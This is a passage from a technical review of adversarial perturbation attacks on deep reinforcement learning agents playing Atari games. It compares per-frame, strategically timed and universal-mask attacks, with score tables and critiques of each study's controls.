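Sparse perturbations were the exception, and in most combinations of game and algorithm they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access. One possible explanation is that networks that learn the same game by different methods share their strongest responses, such as a response to the ball, but differ in their many weak ones. This is a guess, because the fake ball is a single example from one game.

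In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) measured transfer between DQNs more directly. They trained a DQN on their own version of Pong, with three actions and frames of 80 by 80 pixels. At intervals during training, they drew 100 random observations from the agent's memory and tried to make the network choose a randomly picked non-greedy action. They used the fast gradient sign method and a sparse method, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which changes the inputs with the most influence on the desired output.

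The sparse method succeeded on every observation. The fast gradient method's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 additional training observations. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected a second DQN with a similar design. The second network had trained on the same stored experience, so the two had more in common than networks that learn from separate games. The experiment counted how often a perturbation changed the chosen action on a single observation, not how many points the network lost, and a changed action in Pong can be harmless.

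Their other experiment attacked the agent while it was learning. The attacker first trained a DQN to lose at Pong by reversing the sign of its reward. Then, as the target agent learned, the attacker trained a copy on the same observations and perturbed each frame so that the copy would pick the losing agent's action. The target's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed there. Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one changes what the network learns, and it reveals little about the features a DQN learns from clean frames.

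### Aiming at the worst action

The loss that Huang and colleagues use penalises the greedy action, whichever action replaces it. In Pong, some of the six actions move the paddle in the same way, so a successful perturbation may only swap an action for its duplicate. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, instead define an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action $a_w$, the one with the lowest Q-value. The attacker therefore lowers $-\log p_{a_w}$.

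In the second step of their procedure, the attacker moves the observation by several random distances along the gradient direction and finds the greedy action at each point. The attacker then compares the network's Q-values for these actions in the true state and keeps the point that leads to the worst one. This rules out perturbations that change the action without doing harm, as measured by those Q-values.

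Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attack on double DQNs that balance a pole on a cart or drive an underpowered car up a hill. Both the attack and a much simpler method, which adds random noise several times and keeps the most harmful sample, lowered the reward more than the method of Huang and colleagues did. These agents receive a few numbers instead of an image, and in so few dimensions a random search has a good chance of finding a harmful direction. That chance is tiny with the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent, so the comparison is weak evidence about Atari.

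They also found that a Q-learner built from smooth, bell-shaped functions resisted the attacks better than the double DQN did. They suggest that deep networks fit the Q-values with a jagged function, so a small change in the input can shift the outputs abruptly. But the two learners also differed in their training procedures and number of parameters, so the shape of the function may not be the only cause.

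### Planning the damage over a whole game

Both cost functions depend only on the current frame, which can be a mistake for an attacker. Qiaoben and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent's best and worst routes pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its preferred move will push it off the worst route. The strongest attacks since 2021 therefore also learn which actions lead to a bad result later.

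*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, an attack with two parts. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which action the DQN should take in each frame, and its reward is the negative of the DQN's. An "actor" then computes the perturbation within epsilon that gives this action the largest possible lead over the others. The director chooses among at most 18 actions, while an attacker that learned the perturbation directly would have to choose thousands of pixel values. Sun and colleagues also tested a direct attacker with the same amount of training, and it barely lowered the DQN's scores.

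They prove that the best possible director produces the strongest possible attack within the size limit if the actor solves its part exactly. In practice both parts are approximate, so an agent's true worst score can be lower than the measured one.

The table below gives their average scores for DQNs over 1,000 episodes. "Lower the best" is Huang and colleagues' attack, and "raise the worst" is Pattanaik and colleagues' attack. In each row of the table, all attacks have the same limit on how much they can change any pixel.

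| Game | Epsilon | No attack | Random noise | Lower the best | Raise the worst | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 938 | 256 |
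| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 88 | 0 |

The DQN lost every point in Pong under a perturbation of 0.0002, a twentieth of a grey step. Random noise of the same size had no effect in Pong, and its largest effect, in Seaquest, was smaller than the normal variation between episodes. The damage therefore comes from the perturbation's direction, not its size, as the linear model predicts. All of these perturbations, like the attack of Huang and colleagues at 0.001, would disappear if the software rounded the frames to whole grey levels afterwards.

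Attacks that push the agent toward its worst action did less damage than attacks that only push it away from its best action in six of the seven games. This is probably because the worst action starts furthest behind. If the perturbation budget is too small to make it the top-ranked action, the agent may keep its greedy action and lose nothing. Planning also matters less in some games. In Seaquest, adding momentum to the attack on the best action, as Korkmaz had proposed in 2020, reduced the score to 2,337, practically the same as under PA-AD.

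Qiaoben and colleagues plan ahead in a simpler way. They first train a separate agent to score as badly as possible, and then perturb each frame so that the DQN's softmax probabilities match that agent's choices as closely as possible. Their budgets are larger. They limit Euclidean length, with noise levels between 0.004 and 0.014, and their formula suggests that these are typical changes per input, or about one to three and a half grey steps. Here are their average scores over five episodes, for the fast gradient method (one step) and projected gradient descent (ten steps):

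| Game | No attack | Random noise | Lower the best, one step | Lower the best, ten steps | Two-stage, one step | Two-stage, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 275 | 210 | 194 | 14 |
| Pong | 20.5 | 19.9 | −20.6 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 80 | 172 | 47 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 189 | 211 | 308 | 7 |

With ten steps, the two-stage attack brought the agent's score close to the minimum in every game. The extra steps slightly strengthened the attack on the best action in Qbert and Pong but seem to have weakened it in Space Invaders and BeamRider. More thorough optimization only helps if the objective is closely tied to the final score. However, each result comes from five episodes, so some of these differences could be chance.

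Random noise reduced the agents' scores by more than half in Space Invaders and BeamRider. At these budgets, part of the damage comes from a general sensitivity to noise, so the results in those two games are less clear evidence of especially harmful directions than those of Sun and colleagues. The BeamRider agent also played poorly even without an attack, whereas an agent that the same team trained with a different algorithm scored about 15,200.

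In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) make each perturbation depend on the earlier ones. Their attacker is a transformer that takes the recent frames, actions and perturbations and produces the next perturbation in a single pass, without calculating a gradient on the target. It learns from recorded attacks, giving more weight to perturbations that worked better than expected in their situation.

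On Breakout, the new attack reduced a DQN's score from 356 to 6.6, averaged over ten runs. An older learned attack reduced it to 6.4, and the fast gradient method to 34. The weakest of the nine white-box attacks, which perturbs only selected frames, still reduced it to 58. When the attacker lacked the DQN's weights and had to use a substitute network, the new attack reduced the score to 28 and the fast gradient method to 118, so the choice of method matters much more in that setting.

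He and colleagues measured a score of 46 under PA-AD, making it a weaker attack than the fast gradient method, whereas Sun and colleagues found PA-AD stronger in their own games. He and colleagues limit the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the largest change to any pixel, and each team tuned its rivals' methods as well as its own. These differences make it hard to name a single strongest attack. A more dependable finding across teams and games is that an attacker with access to the weights can eliminate most of an ordinary DQN's score.

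### Changing what the picture shows

All of these attacks leave the picture recognisable. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes recent defences look better than they are, because an attack with a size limit hardly changes what the image depicts. In their driving simulator example, an attack that can change every pixel by up to 15 grey levels adds obvious noise but leaves the pedestrians visible and in place.

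Their own attack, SHIFT, has no such size limit. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, which they train on normal play to generate a plausible next frame from the previous ones. The attacker steers the model towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state, and a second network steers it away from pictures that look unlike the game. One version of the attack removes the pedestrian from the crossing, and another shows the car already past the crossing, so in both cases the agent drives on. They report that SHIFT cuts rewards by more than half in various environments, including against the best defences they tested.

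An agent with perfect knowledge of the game could also be fooled by these pictures, so a low score under SHIFT is not evidence that the Q-values rest on meaningless patterns. The paper counts a perturbation as changing a frame's meaning if the nearest picture that the game could really produce is no longer the original frame. An invisible perturbation in Pong does not change the meaning by this definition, because the nearest real frame is still the original.

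The fake ball is a borderline case. Pong never shows two balls, so the nearest real frame is one with a ball removed. Removing the fake ball restores the true frame, and removing the real one leaves a ball lower than in the true frame. If the balls are equally bright, both frames are about equally close, and it's impossible to tell from the picture alone which is right.

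## Experiments that perturb only chosen moments

Perturbing every frame is wasteful, because in many frames the choice of action hardly matters, such as when the Pong ball is still far from the paddle. An attacker can use the victim's own Q-values to choose which few frames to perturb. How well this works is also evidence about the network. If mistakes lose the most points in frames where the Q-values differ most between actions, then the Q-values reflect which moments decide the game, even if a perturbation can still flip the action at those moments.

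### The preference score

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically timed attack. They start from an optimisation problem: choose a limited number of steps in an episode, and a perturbation for each, so that the agent's total reward is as low as possible. An episode of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ choices of when to attack, and every attack changes the frames that follow, so they replace the exact problem with a simple rule for each frame:

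1. Turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and subtract the lowest probability from the highest. This is the preference score,
$$c(s) = \max_a p_a - \min_a p_a$$
where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$. The softmax has a temperature, a number that divides the Q-values first, which is 1 in their experiments.
2. Compare the score with a threshold β, and leave the frame alone if the score is lower.
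3. Otherwise, use the Carlini–Wagner method to find a small perturbation that makes the agent take its least-preferred action. The search stops once no pixel changes by more than about 0.007, or just under two grey steps.

Here is the score for two invented states with three actions each:

| State | Q-values | Probabilities | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | 0.37 |
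| Even | 2.0, 1.95, 1.9 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker perturbs the lopsided state and ignores the even one.

The action gap in the lopsided state is only 0.1, so a small perturbation can make the agent switch to the runner-up. By the network's estimate, that switch lowers the return by only 0.1. Forcing the worst action lowers the estimated return by 1.5, but the attacker has to overcome a difference of 1.5. In the linear model, this takes a perturbation 15 times as large if the weight differences are similar. The agent's choice is easier still to change in the even state, where no switch lowers the estimated return by more than 0.1. The preference score therefore measures how much a mistake could lower the return, not how easily an attacker can cause one.

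At very small perturbation sizes, choosing high-score moments and pushing the agent towards its worst action can work against each other, since a high score means that the worst action's Q-value is far below the best one's. This fits the earlier finding that pushing a DQN towards its worst action usually did less damage than pushing it away from its best one. Those attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001, a seventh of what Lin and colleagues allow. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) reports that some attackers use the opposite rule and perturb only frames where the Q-values have a low variance, to keep the attack stealthy.

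The score also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If "up" has a Q-value of 0.7 at a decisive moment in Pong and the other five actions have −0.9, the score is 0.40. In a Seaquest state where the best of 18 actions leads each of the others by 0.2, the score is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.3 would not trigger an attack. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by trying many thresholds and plotting the agent's reward against the share of steps attacked.

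### A quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues attacked DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, their timed attack did as much damage as an attack on every step while perturbing only 25% of the steps. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, when the agent strongly preferred "up", made it press "down" and eventually miss the ball. A perturbation at step 25, with the ball far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward.

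The DQNs were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong. Huang and colleagues had also found DQNs the most vulnerable, but in their experiments Pong was one of the games where the difference was clearest. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally outperforms DQN on Atari. Two algorithms are too few to support this. The preference score also isn't quite comparable between them, because for A3C it uses the policy's own action probabilities, while for a DQN it uses a softmax that plays no part in choosing actions.

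More seriously, the 25% figure comes from comparing the timed attack only with an attack on every step, so it doesn't show whether attacking a random quarter of the steps would have worked as well.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, come closer to a proper control. They attacked an A3C agent on Pong using the fast gradient sign method with an epsilon of 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, was not very effective. Perturbing frames only when the network's estimate of the state's value was above 1.4 did much more damage, using about 120 frames per episode.

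The number of perturbations was almost the same, so their timing must explain the difference, though not necessarily because the chosen moments were important. The value of a state changes gradually during a rally, so frames above the threshold probably come in runs. Several wrong actions in a row can carry the paddle a long way, while an agent that makes one mistake every ten frames has nine frames to correct it. A better control would perturb runs of the same length at random moments.

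A high value also doesn't imply a high preference score. When a Pong agent is about to score, its Q-values are high but nearly equal, so its preference score is low. Kos and Song wanted to disrupt the agent when it was close to a reward, but the action must also have mattered in some of the frames they attacked, or the attack would have failed.

Li, Pan and Cambria tested timing on DQNs in five games. Their attacker is a second DQN, which looks at each frame and decides whether to perturb it. They compared it with the strategically timed attack and with a "uniform" attack, and rated each one by the average of two numbers. One is the share of perturbations that changed the action minus the share of frames perturbed. The other is the share of the agent's score range that the attack destroyed. These are the results when all three used projected gradient descent:

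| Game | Uniform | Strategically timed | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Seaquest | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Boxing | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

They credit the uniform attack to Huang and colleagues, who perturbed every frame, but an attack on every frame cannot score above 0.5 under this formula. The uniform attack scored 0.81 in Pong, so it must have left more than half of the frames unperturbed. It is therefore probably close to an attack at random times, which makes the comparison more informative than the one with an attack on every step.

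The preference score did better than this baseline in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing and worse in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby. The split was the same with the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner method, so it probably isn't due to chance, even though each result averages only three tests. The rating combines damage with the number of frames perturbed, so an attack can improve its rating by perturbing fewer frames without making the agent lose more points. Li, Pan and Cambria also trained the learned attacker to maximise this same rating, which makes its lead less impressive.

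In three Pong examples, the DQN scored about 18 without an attack. Attacks on 56%, 15% and 4% of the frames reduced its score to −9.4, −8.7 and −11.4 respectively, so the attack that perturbed the fewest frames did the most damage.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment and carry an internal state from step to step, instead includes some attacks that perturb every *n*th frame. These attacks test whether occasional false observations build up in the agent's memory. A DQN has no memory beyond its four stacked frames, so a single perturbation can do lasting harm only by changing the state of the game, for example by leaving the paddle in the wrong place.

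### How few frames are enough

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, choose frames by the entropy of the action probabilities, rescaled so that 1 means all actions are equally likely. Entropy is low when one action stands out. In Pong, it was low when the ball was close to the paddle and near 1 when the ball was far away. Their attacker has access only to the network's inputs and outputs, and uses a genetic algorithm to find which pixels to change. The algorithm repeatedly combines and varies its best candidates. A changed pixel can take any grey value, so the perturbations cover a tiny area but are not faint.

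On Breakout, changing one pixel in about six frames per game reduced a DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. That is about 1% of the 535 frames in an average game, or about one frame for each of the player's five lives. An agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization also lost much of its reward, but the attacker had to perturb 27 frames.

In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN's score stayed fairly stable until the entropy threshold was close to 1. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because a DQN produces Q-values instead of probabilities, so fewer frames fall below a given threshold. The decisive Pong moment described above supports this explanation, since its entropy is still 0.84 even with a Q-value of 0.7 for "up" and −0.9 for every other action. A timing rule based on a softmax can therefore make a DQN look robust because the rule rarely triggers an attack.

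The critical-point attack ignores the network's preferences and looks ahead in the game instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For Atari, it predicts the console's memory instead of the picture. At each step, the attacker:

- predicts where the game will be a few steps later if the agent plays normally;
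- makes the same prediction for every possible short sequence of forced actions;
- measures how far each outcome departs from normal play, using a danger measure designed for the game;
- attacks if the largest departure is above a threshold, and otherwise waits for the next step.

In Pong, the danger measure is the distance between the ball and the paddle multiplied by the probability that the ball is approaching the right edge. If the threshold is too low, the attacker wastes perturbations on minor deviations, and if it is too high, the attacker may never find a moment to attack.

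The same paper introduces the antagonist attack, which needs no danger measure. It trains a second agent to decide when to attack and which action to force, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report how many steps each method needed to break the agent:

| Game | Strategically timed | Critical-point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
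| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS (car racing) | about 80 | 1 | not tested |

The Atari counts seem to cover a single life or point, since six steps made up 9% of the total in Pong. That share is much lower than the 25% average that Lin and colleagues found for the same timing rule. None of the victims was a DQN. All used A3C except the TORCS agents in the critical-point attack, which used a method for continuous steering. The counts also depend on the assumption that a perturbation can force any action the attacker wants. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use the Carlini–Wagner method for this because it can reach a 100% success rate on individual inputs. The step counts therefore measure how few mistakes are enough to ruin a game, not how large the perturbations must be.

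### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' other method, the enchanting attack, is meant to bring the agent to a chosen target state within $H$ steps. A video prediction model, trained on recorded play, predicts the frame that would follow a given sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frame is closest to the target, and samples again from a distribution fitted to those. After five rounds, it takes the best sequence and computes a perturbation to make the agent take its first action. The attacker plans again from the new state after each step, so it can recover from a failed perturbation.

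To avoid hand-picking easy targets, Lin and colleagues let the agent play to some point, saved the game, took $H$ random actions and used the resulting state as the target. They then started the attack from the saved game. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games, against both DQN and A3C agents. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model's predictions were less accurate.

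These rates may overstate the attack's effect for nearby targets. An attack succeeds if the agent ends within a fixed distance of the target image, and an undisturbed agent would often be close to a target only one or two steps away. Results for targets further ahead are more informative, because the attacker had to control the agent throughout a longer stretch of play, whatever the preference scores were along the way. Since the failures came mostly from poor predictions of the game, the perturbations themselves seem to have worked at ordinary moments as well as decisive ones.

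The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) groups the enchanting attack with methods that have a short-term objective. This is accurate for each perturbation, which is designed only to induce the next action, but the sequence of actions comes from a plan that covers the whole stretch of time steps.

### Do large Q-differences mark decisive moments?

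A DQN's preference score comes from its own Q-values, so a high preference score doesn't prove that a moment matters in the game. The Q-values might differ widely because of an approximation error, and an attacker would still select that frame. The game's score isn't computed from Q-values, so it can be used to check the selection. If the large differences had nothing to do with the game, attacking the selected frames would lower the game's score no more than attacking the same number of random frames.

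The evidence from scores favours a real connection, but not in every game. The preference score beat the uniform attack in three of the five games that Li, Pan and Cambria tested. Kos and Song's result also favours a connection for the value of a state, subject to the caveat about runs of frames.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared the preference score with a measure of danger that doesn't come from the network. In Pong and Breakout, where the danger measure uses the positions of the ball and paddle, the two rose and fell at similar times. In TORCS they disagreed. The danger measure was highest near a corner, where one wrong turn can crash the car, while the preference score was highest on a straight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent can earn more reward on the straight, so it has a strong preference there even though a mistake isn't critical.

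The TORCS case is weaker evidence against Q-values than it seems, because the agent used A3C, whose action probabilities measure how settled the policy is on one steering angle. Accurate Q-values would also include all the reward lost after a crash, so they should differ most between actions near the corner. Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby are stronger evidence, since the victims there were DQNs.

The most direct test is to make the agent act badly at a given moment and measure the loss. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces several consecutive actions with random ones and records the drop in discounted reward over a much longer period, repeating this until the average is precise. It finds that this "true criticality" often has a noisy relationship with a proxy score that is quick to compute. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a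 clear relationship between its proxy and the number of random actions an agent can tolerate, although the proxy's accuracy in predicting the true loss is significantly limited. Random actions are milder than those an attacker would choose, so these measurements may understate how much some moments matter.

A DQN's Q-values therefore probably carry real information about when a game like Pong is decided. Detecting that a decisive moment is near is easier than choosing the right action, because it requires only a rough cue, such as a bright spot moving through the right half of the screen, while returning the ball requires an accurate estimate of its height. The opponent's paddle could serve as the cue just as well as the ball.

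The attack can also time its perturbations well even when the network is extremely fragile, because the attacker computes the preference score on the clean frame. Computing the score again on the perturbed frame would help separate two kinds of failure. If the score stayed high, the perturbation would have changed which action looks best without hiding that the choice matters, whereas if it collapsed, the perturbation would also have disturbed whatever the network uses to detect that the choice matters.

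## Experiments that reuse one perturbation across frames and games

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every frame they alter, although in the linear model a single one would often be enough. Only experiments can show how well a single perturbation transfers across frames and games in deep networks. If one pattern of pixel changes makes an agent play badly throughout a game, the weakness lies in the network or the game rather than in particular frames. If the same pattern also works in other games, the networks that play them must have something in common.

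### One mask for a whole game

Because consecutive frames of a game look much alike, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a perturbation on a few selected frames and reusing it on later ones. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed a single perturbation, or mask, before the game began and added it to every frame.

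They attacked agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms on Pong, Freeway and Breakout. The attacker records one episode and copies the victim's network. The main version of the attack keeps only the frames where the softmax probabilities of the actions vary more than average, a criterion adapted from the preference score of Lin and colleagues. It then builds the mask in a loop:

1. Start with a mask of zeros and go through the recorded frames one at a time.
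2. If the current mask already changes the greedy action in a frame, move on. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that does so and add it to the mask.
3. Cut back any pixel change that exceeds the size limit.
4. Repeat until the mask changes the greedy action in 95% of the frames.

This mask has a separate pattern for each of the four stacked frames. A second version uses the same pattern for all four, so the attacker chooses only 7,056 numbers. A third version skips the loop and takes the sign of the gradient averaged over several recorded frames, like a fast gradient attack computed once and then kept fixed.

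The table gives the DQN's average scores over ten episodes. "New each frame" is the ordinary fast gradient sign method.

| Game | Limit per pixel | No attack | New each frame | Mask, four patterns | Mask, one pattern | Mask, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 21 | −21 | −21 | −19.8 | −21 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 21 | −19.9 | −20.8 | −20.0 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 34 | 0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
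| Freeway | 0.02 | 34 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Random noise within the limit of 0.01 caused no significant drop. Schott and colleagues describe universal masks as less effective than perturbations fitted to each observation, but the difference is barely visible at these sizes. It is clearer at smaller sizes. The four-pattern mask needed a limit of about 0.004, or one grey step, to halve the score in every combination of game and algorithm, whereas the planned per-frame attack of Sun and colleagues made a Pong DQN lose every point at 0.0002. However, a mask of one grey step or more is large enough to survive rounding to 8-bit values.

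One reason a single mask works so well is that the frames of an Atari game are nearly identical. In Pong, only the ball, the paddles and the score change. Tekgul and Marchal tested this explanation by running the averaged-gradient attack on a classifier of ImageNet photographs, which have much less in common. The attack changed the label of at most 30% of the images, compared with 78% for a mask built by the loop. So much of the averaged gradient's success comes from the similarity of the frames, though a single mask built by the loop can also work on very different pictures.

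*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) uses precomputed masks to steer an agent towards actions the attacker chooses. There is one mask for each action, computed from 10,000 recorded frames as the small change to the newest frame that makes the agent most likely to take that action on average. At every step of play, the attacker chooses an action and adds the matching mask. Hussenot and colleagues tested this by making a DQN imitate an agent trained with Rainbow, a stronger algorithm, on games where Rainbow scores much higher. Raising a score is a more demanding test than lowering it, which almost any disruption can do, because the agent must take the right action at the right moment. They report that the masks can make an agent's behaviour match the chosen policy, and that they also work on frames the attacker had not recorded. They hypothesise that each mask moves all the observations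 together into a region where the network chooses one particular action.

### A direction taken from a single frame

All of these masks were fitted to many frames, so the optimisation might have found a rare pattern that suits them all. Korkmaz ran a stricter test in 2022, computing a direction from one randomly chosen frame and adding it everywhere. She used double DQNs trained with prioritized replay, which revisits the experiences with the largest errors more often. The games were BankHeist, RoadRunner, JamesBond, CrazyClimber, TimePilot and Pong.

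She computed each direction with either the Carlini–Wagner method or its sparser elastic-net version, then scaled it to a fixed Euclidean length κ. She chose κ so that Gaussian noise of that length was nearly harmless, as her definition of a high-sensitivity direction requires. She compared three settings:

- **Fresh direction:** a new direction for every frame, as in an ordinary attack.
- **Fixed direction:** a direction from one random frame of one episode, added to every frame of another episode.
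- **Borrowed direction:** a direction from a random frame of a different game, added to every frame.

Scores in different games are not comparable, so Korkmaz measures the impact, which is the score lost as a share of the most the agent could lose:

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}}$$

Here $\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the agent's normal score, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is its score in the tested setting, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is its score if it takes the worst action in every state. A Pong agent that normally wins 21–0 but ties under attack has lost half of the possible 42 points, so the impact is 0.5.

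The table below gives the average impact over ten episodes. "EN" stands for elastic-net and "CW" for Carlini–Wagner.

| Game | Fresh, EN | Fresh, CW | Fixed, EN | Fixed, CW | Borrowed, EN | Borrowed, CW | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
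| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The elastic-net columns support the claim that sensitive directions carry over between frames. A direction from one arbitrary frame had an impact of at least 0.52 in every game, while the impact of noise of the same length never exceeded 0.08. Carlini–Wagner directions carried over less well, with a large impact in RoadRunner, CrazyClimber and Pong, a modest one in TimePilot, and almost none in BankHeist and JamesBond.

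In four games, the fixed elastic-net direction did more damage than a fresh one. The difference was largest in JamesBond, at 0.61 for the fixed direction and 0.10 for the fresh one. Korkmaz explains that the fresh directions made the agent choose different actions in different frames, while the fixed direction kept pushing it towards action 12. The player has to jump over obstacles, and repeating action 12 keeps the jumps too short. The way she computes the directions probably contributes too. A fresh direction leads to the nearest change of action, often to the second-ranked action, which may be nearly as good as the greedy one.

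### Where the changed decisions go

To see what a fixed direction does to the agent's choices, Korkmaz recorded the action the agent took in each perturbed frame and the one it would have taken without the perturbation. She then calculated how many of the changed decisions went to one type of action:

| Game | Action type | Share of changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | action 1 | 0.71 |
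| BankHeist | action 16 | 0.38 |
| JamesBond | action 12 | 0.35 |
| RoadRunner | actions 4 and 12 (both move left) | 0.28 |
| TimePilot | action 1 | 0.19 |

She argues that a shift towards one action from many different states is evidence of a non-robust feature that the network uses to choose that action. She notes that the absence of such a shift does not rule out a non-robust feature, since a feature could lead to different actions in different states.

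In JamesBond, only about a third of the changed decisions went to action 12, so the figures are less uniform than the explanation suggests. That share is still high, because the game has at least 13 actions and an even spread would send at most about 8% to each. In RoadRunner, two of the 18 actions received 28% of the changed decisions, compared with about 11% expected by chance. TimePilot's 19% is harder to interpret, since some action always receives the largest share.

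CrazyClimber has the highest share, but it may be the least informative. Korkmaz reports that the agent there got stuck in one state, where almost any other action would have freed it. A stuck agent keeps seeing nearly the same frame, and each repetition counts as another decision shifted to action 1. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the actions the agent would have chosen without the perturbation were distributed much as in normal play, which suggests that it still encountered a normal range of situations. The concentration in JamesBond and RoadRunner is therefore better evidence that the perturbation consistently pushes the agent toward one action, even though the shares are lower.

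Even there, a perturbation that consistently favors one action is only weak evidence of a useful feature. In the linear model, adding an action's weight vector to the observation raises that action's Q-value in every frame, even if the weights have never helped to predict any reward.

### Borrowing a direction from another game

Korkmaz (2022) claims that different games share high-sensitivity directions. The elastic-net results seem to support this, with impacts from 0.31 in TimePilot to 0.99 in CrazyClimber. In comparisons between pairs of games, directions transferred both from RoadRunner to other games and from other games to RoadRunner. In half of the games, a direction from another game did at least as much damage as the game's own. However, each game had five possible sources of outside directions and only one of its own, which gave the outside directions more chances to match or exceed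 it.

The Carlini–Wagner method gave different results. Borrowed directions had a large impact in RoadRunner (0.92) and Pong (0.97) and some impact in JamesBond (0.30), but in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot they did no more harm than noise. Weak directions alone do not explain this, since CrazyClimber's own fixed direction had an impact of 0.96, compared with 0.04 for the borrowed one. Whether two games share a direction therefore depends on how the experimenter computes it.

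The two kinds of direction have the same length but distribute it differently. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all 28,224 inputs changes each by 0.006, or about one and a half grey steps. Concentrated on 100 inputs, it changes each by 0.1, or about 25 grey steps. Carlini–Wagner perturbations are closer to the first case and elastic-net perturbations to the second. A few strong local changes might disturb almost any network trained on Atari games, as a fake object would, whereas a faint pattern spread over the screen has to match the weights of a particular network. This would also fit Huang and colleagues' finding that sparse perturbations transferred between algorithms better than dense ones.

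The Gaussian control can't rule this out, because Gaussian noise is spread over the whole screen. That makes it a reasonable control for a Carlini–Wagner direction but a poor one for a sparse direction. Moving the elastic-net direction's changes to random pixels would preserve both its length and its concentration. If the shuffled pattern did as much damage in another game, the original would contain nothing specific that the two games share.

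In JamesBond, directions borrowed from other games did more damage than the game's own with both methods, at 0.91 against 0.61 and 0.30 against 0.02. This is a reason for caution about the idea that a direction is harmful because it reverses a feature the network learned from its game, since the game's own frames should then be the better place to find it.

### Tests on other networks

No independent team appears to have repeated the cross-game experiment. There is much stronger evidence that one direction works across the frames of a single game, because Tekgul and Marchal found this independently of Hussenot and colleagues, using different methods.

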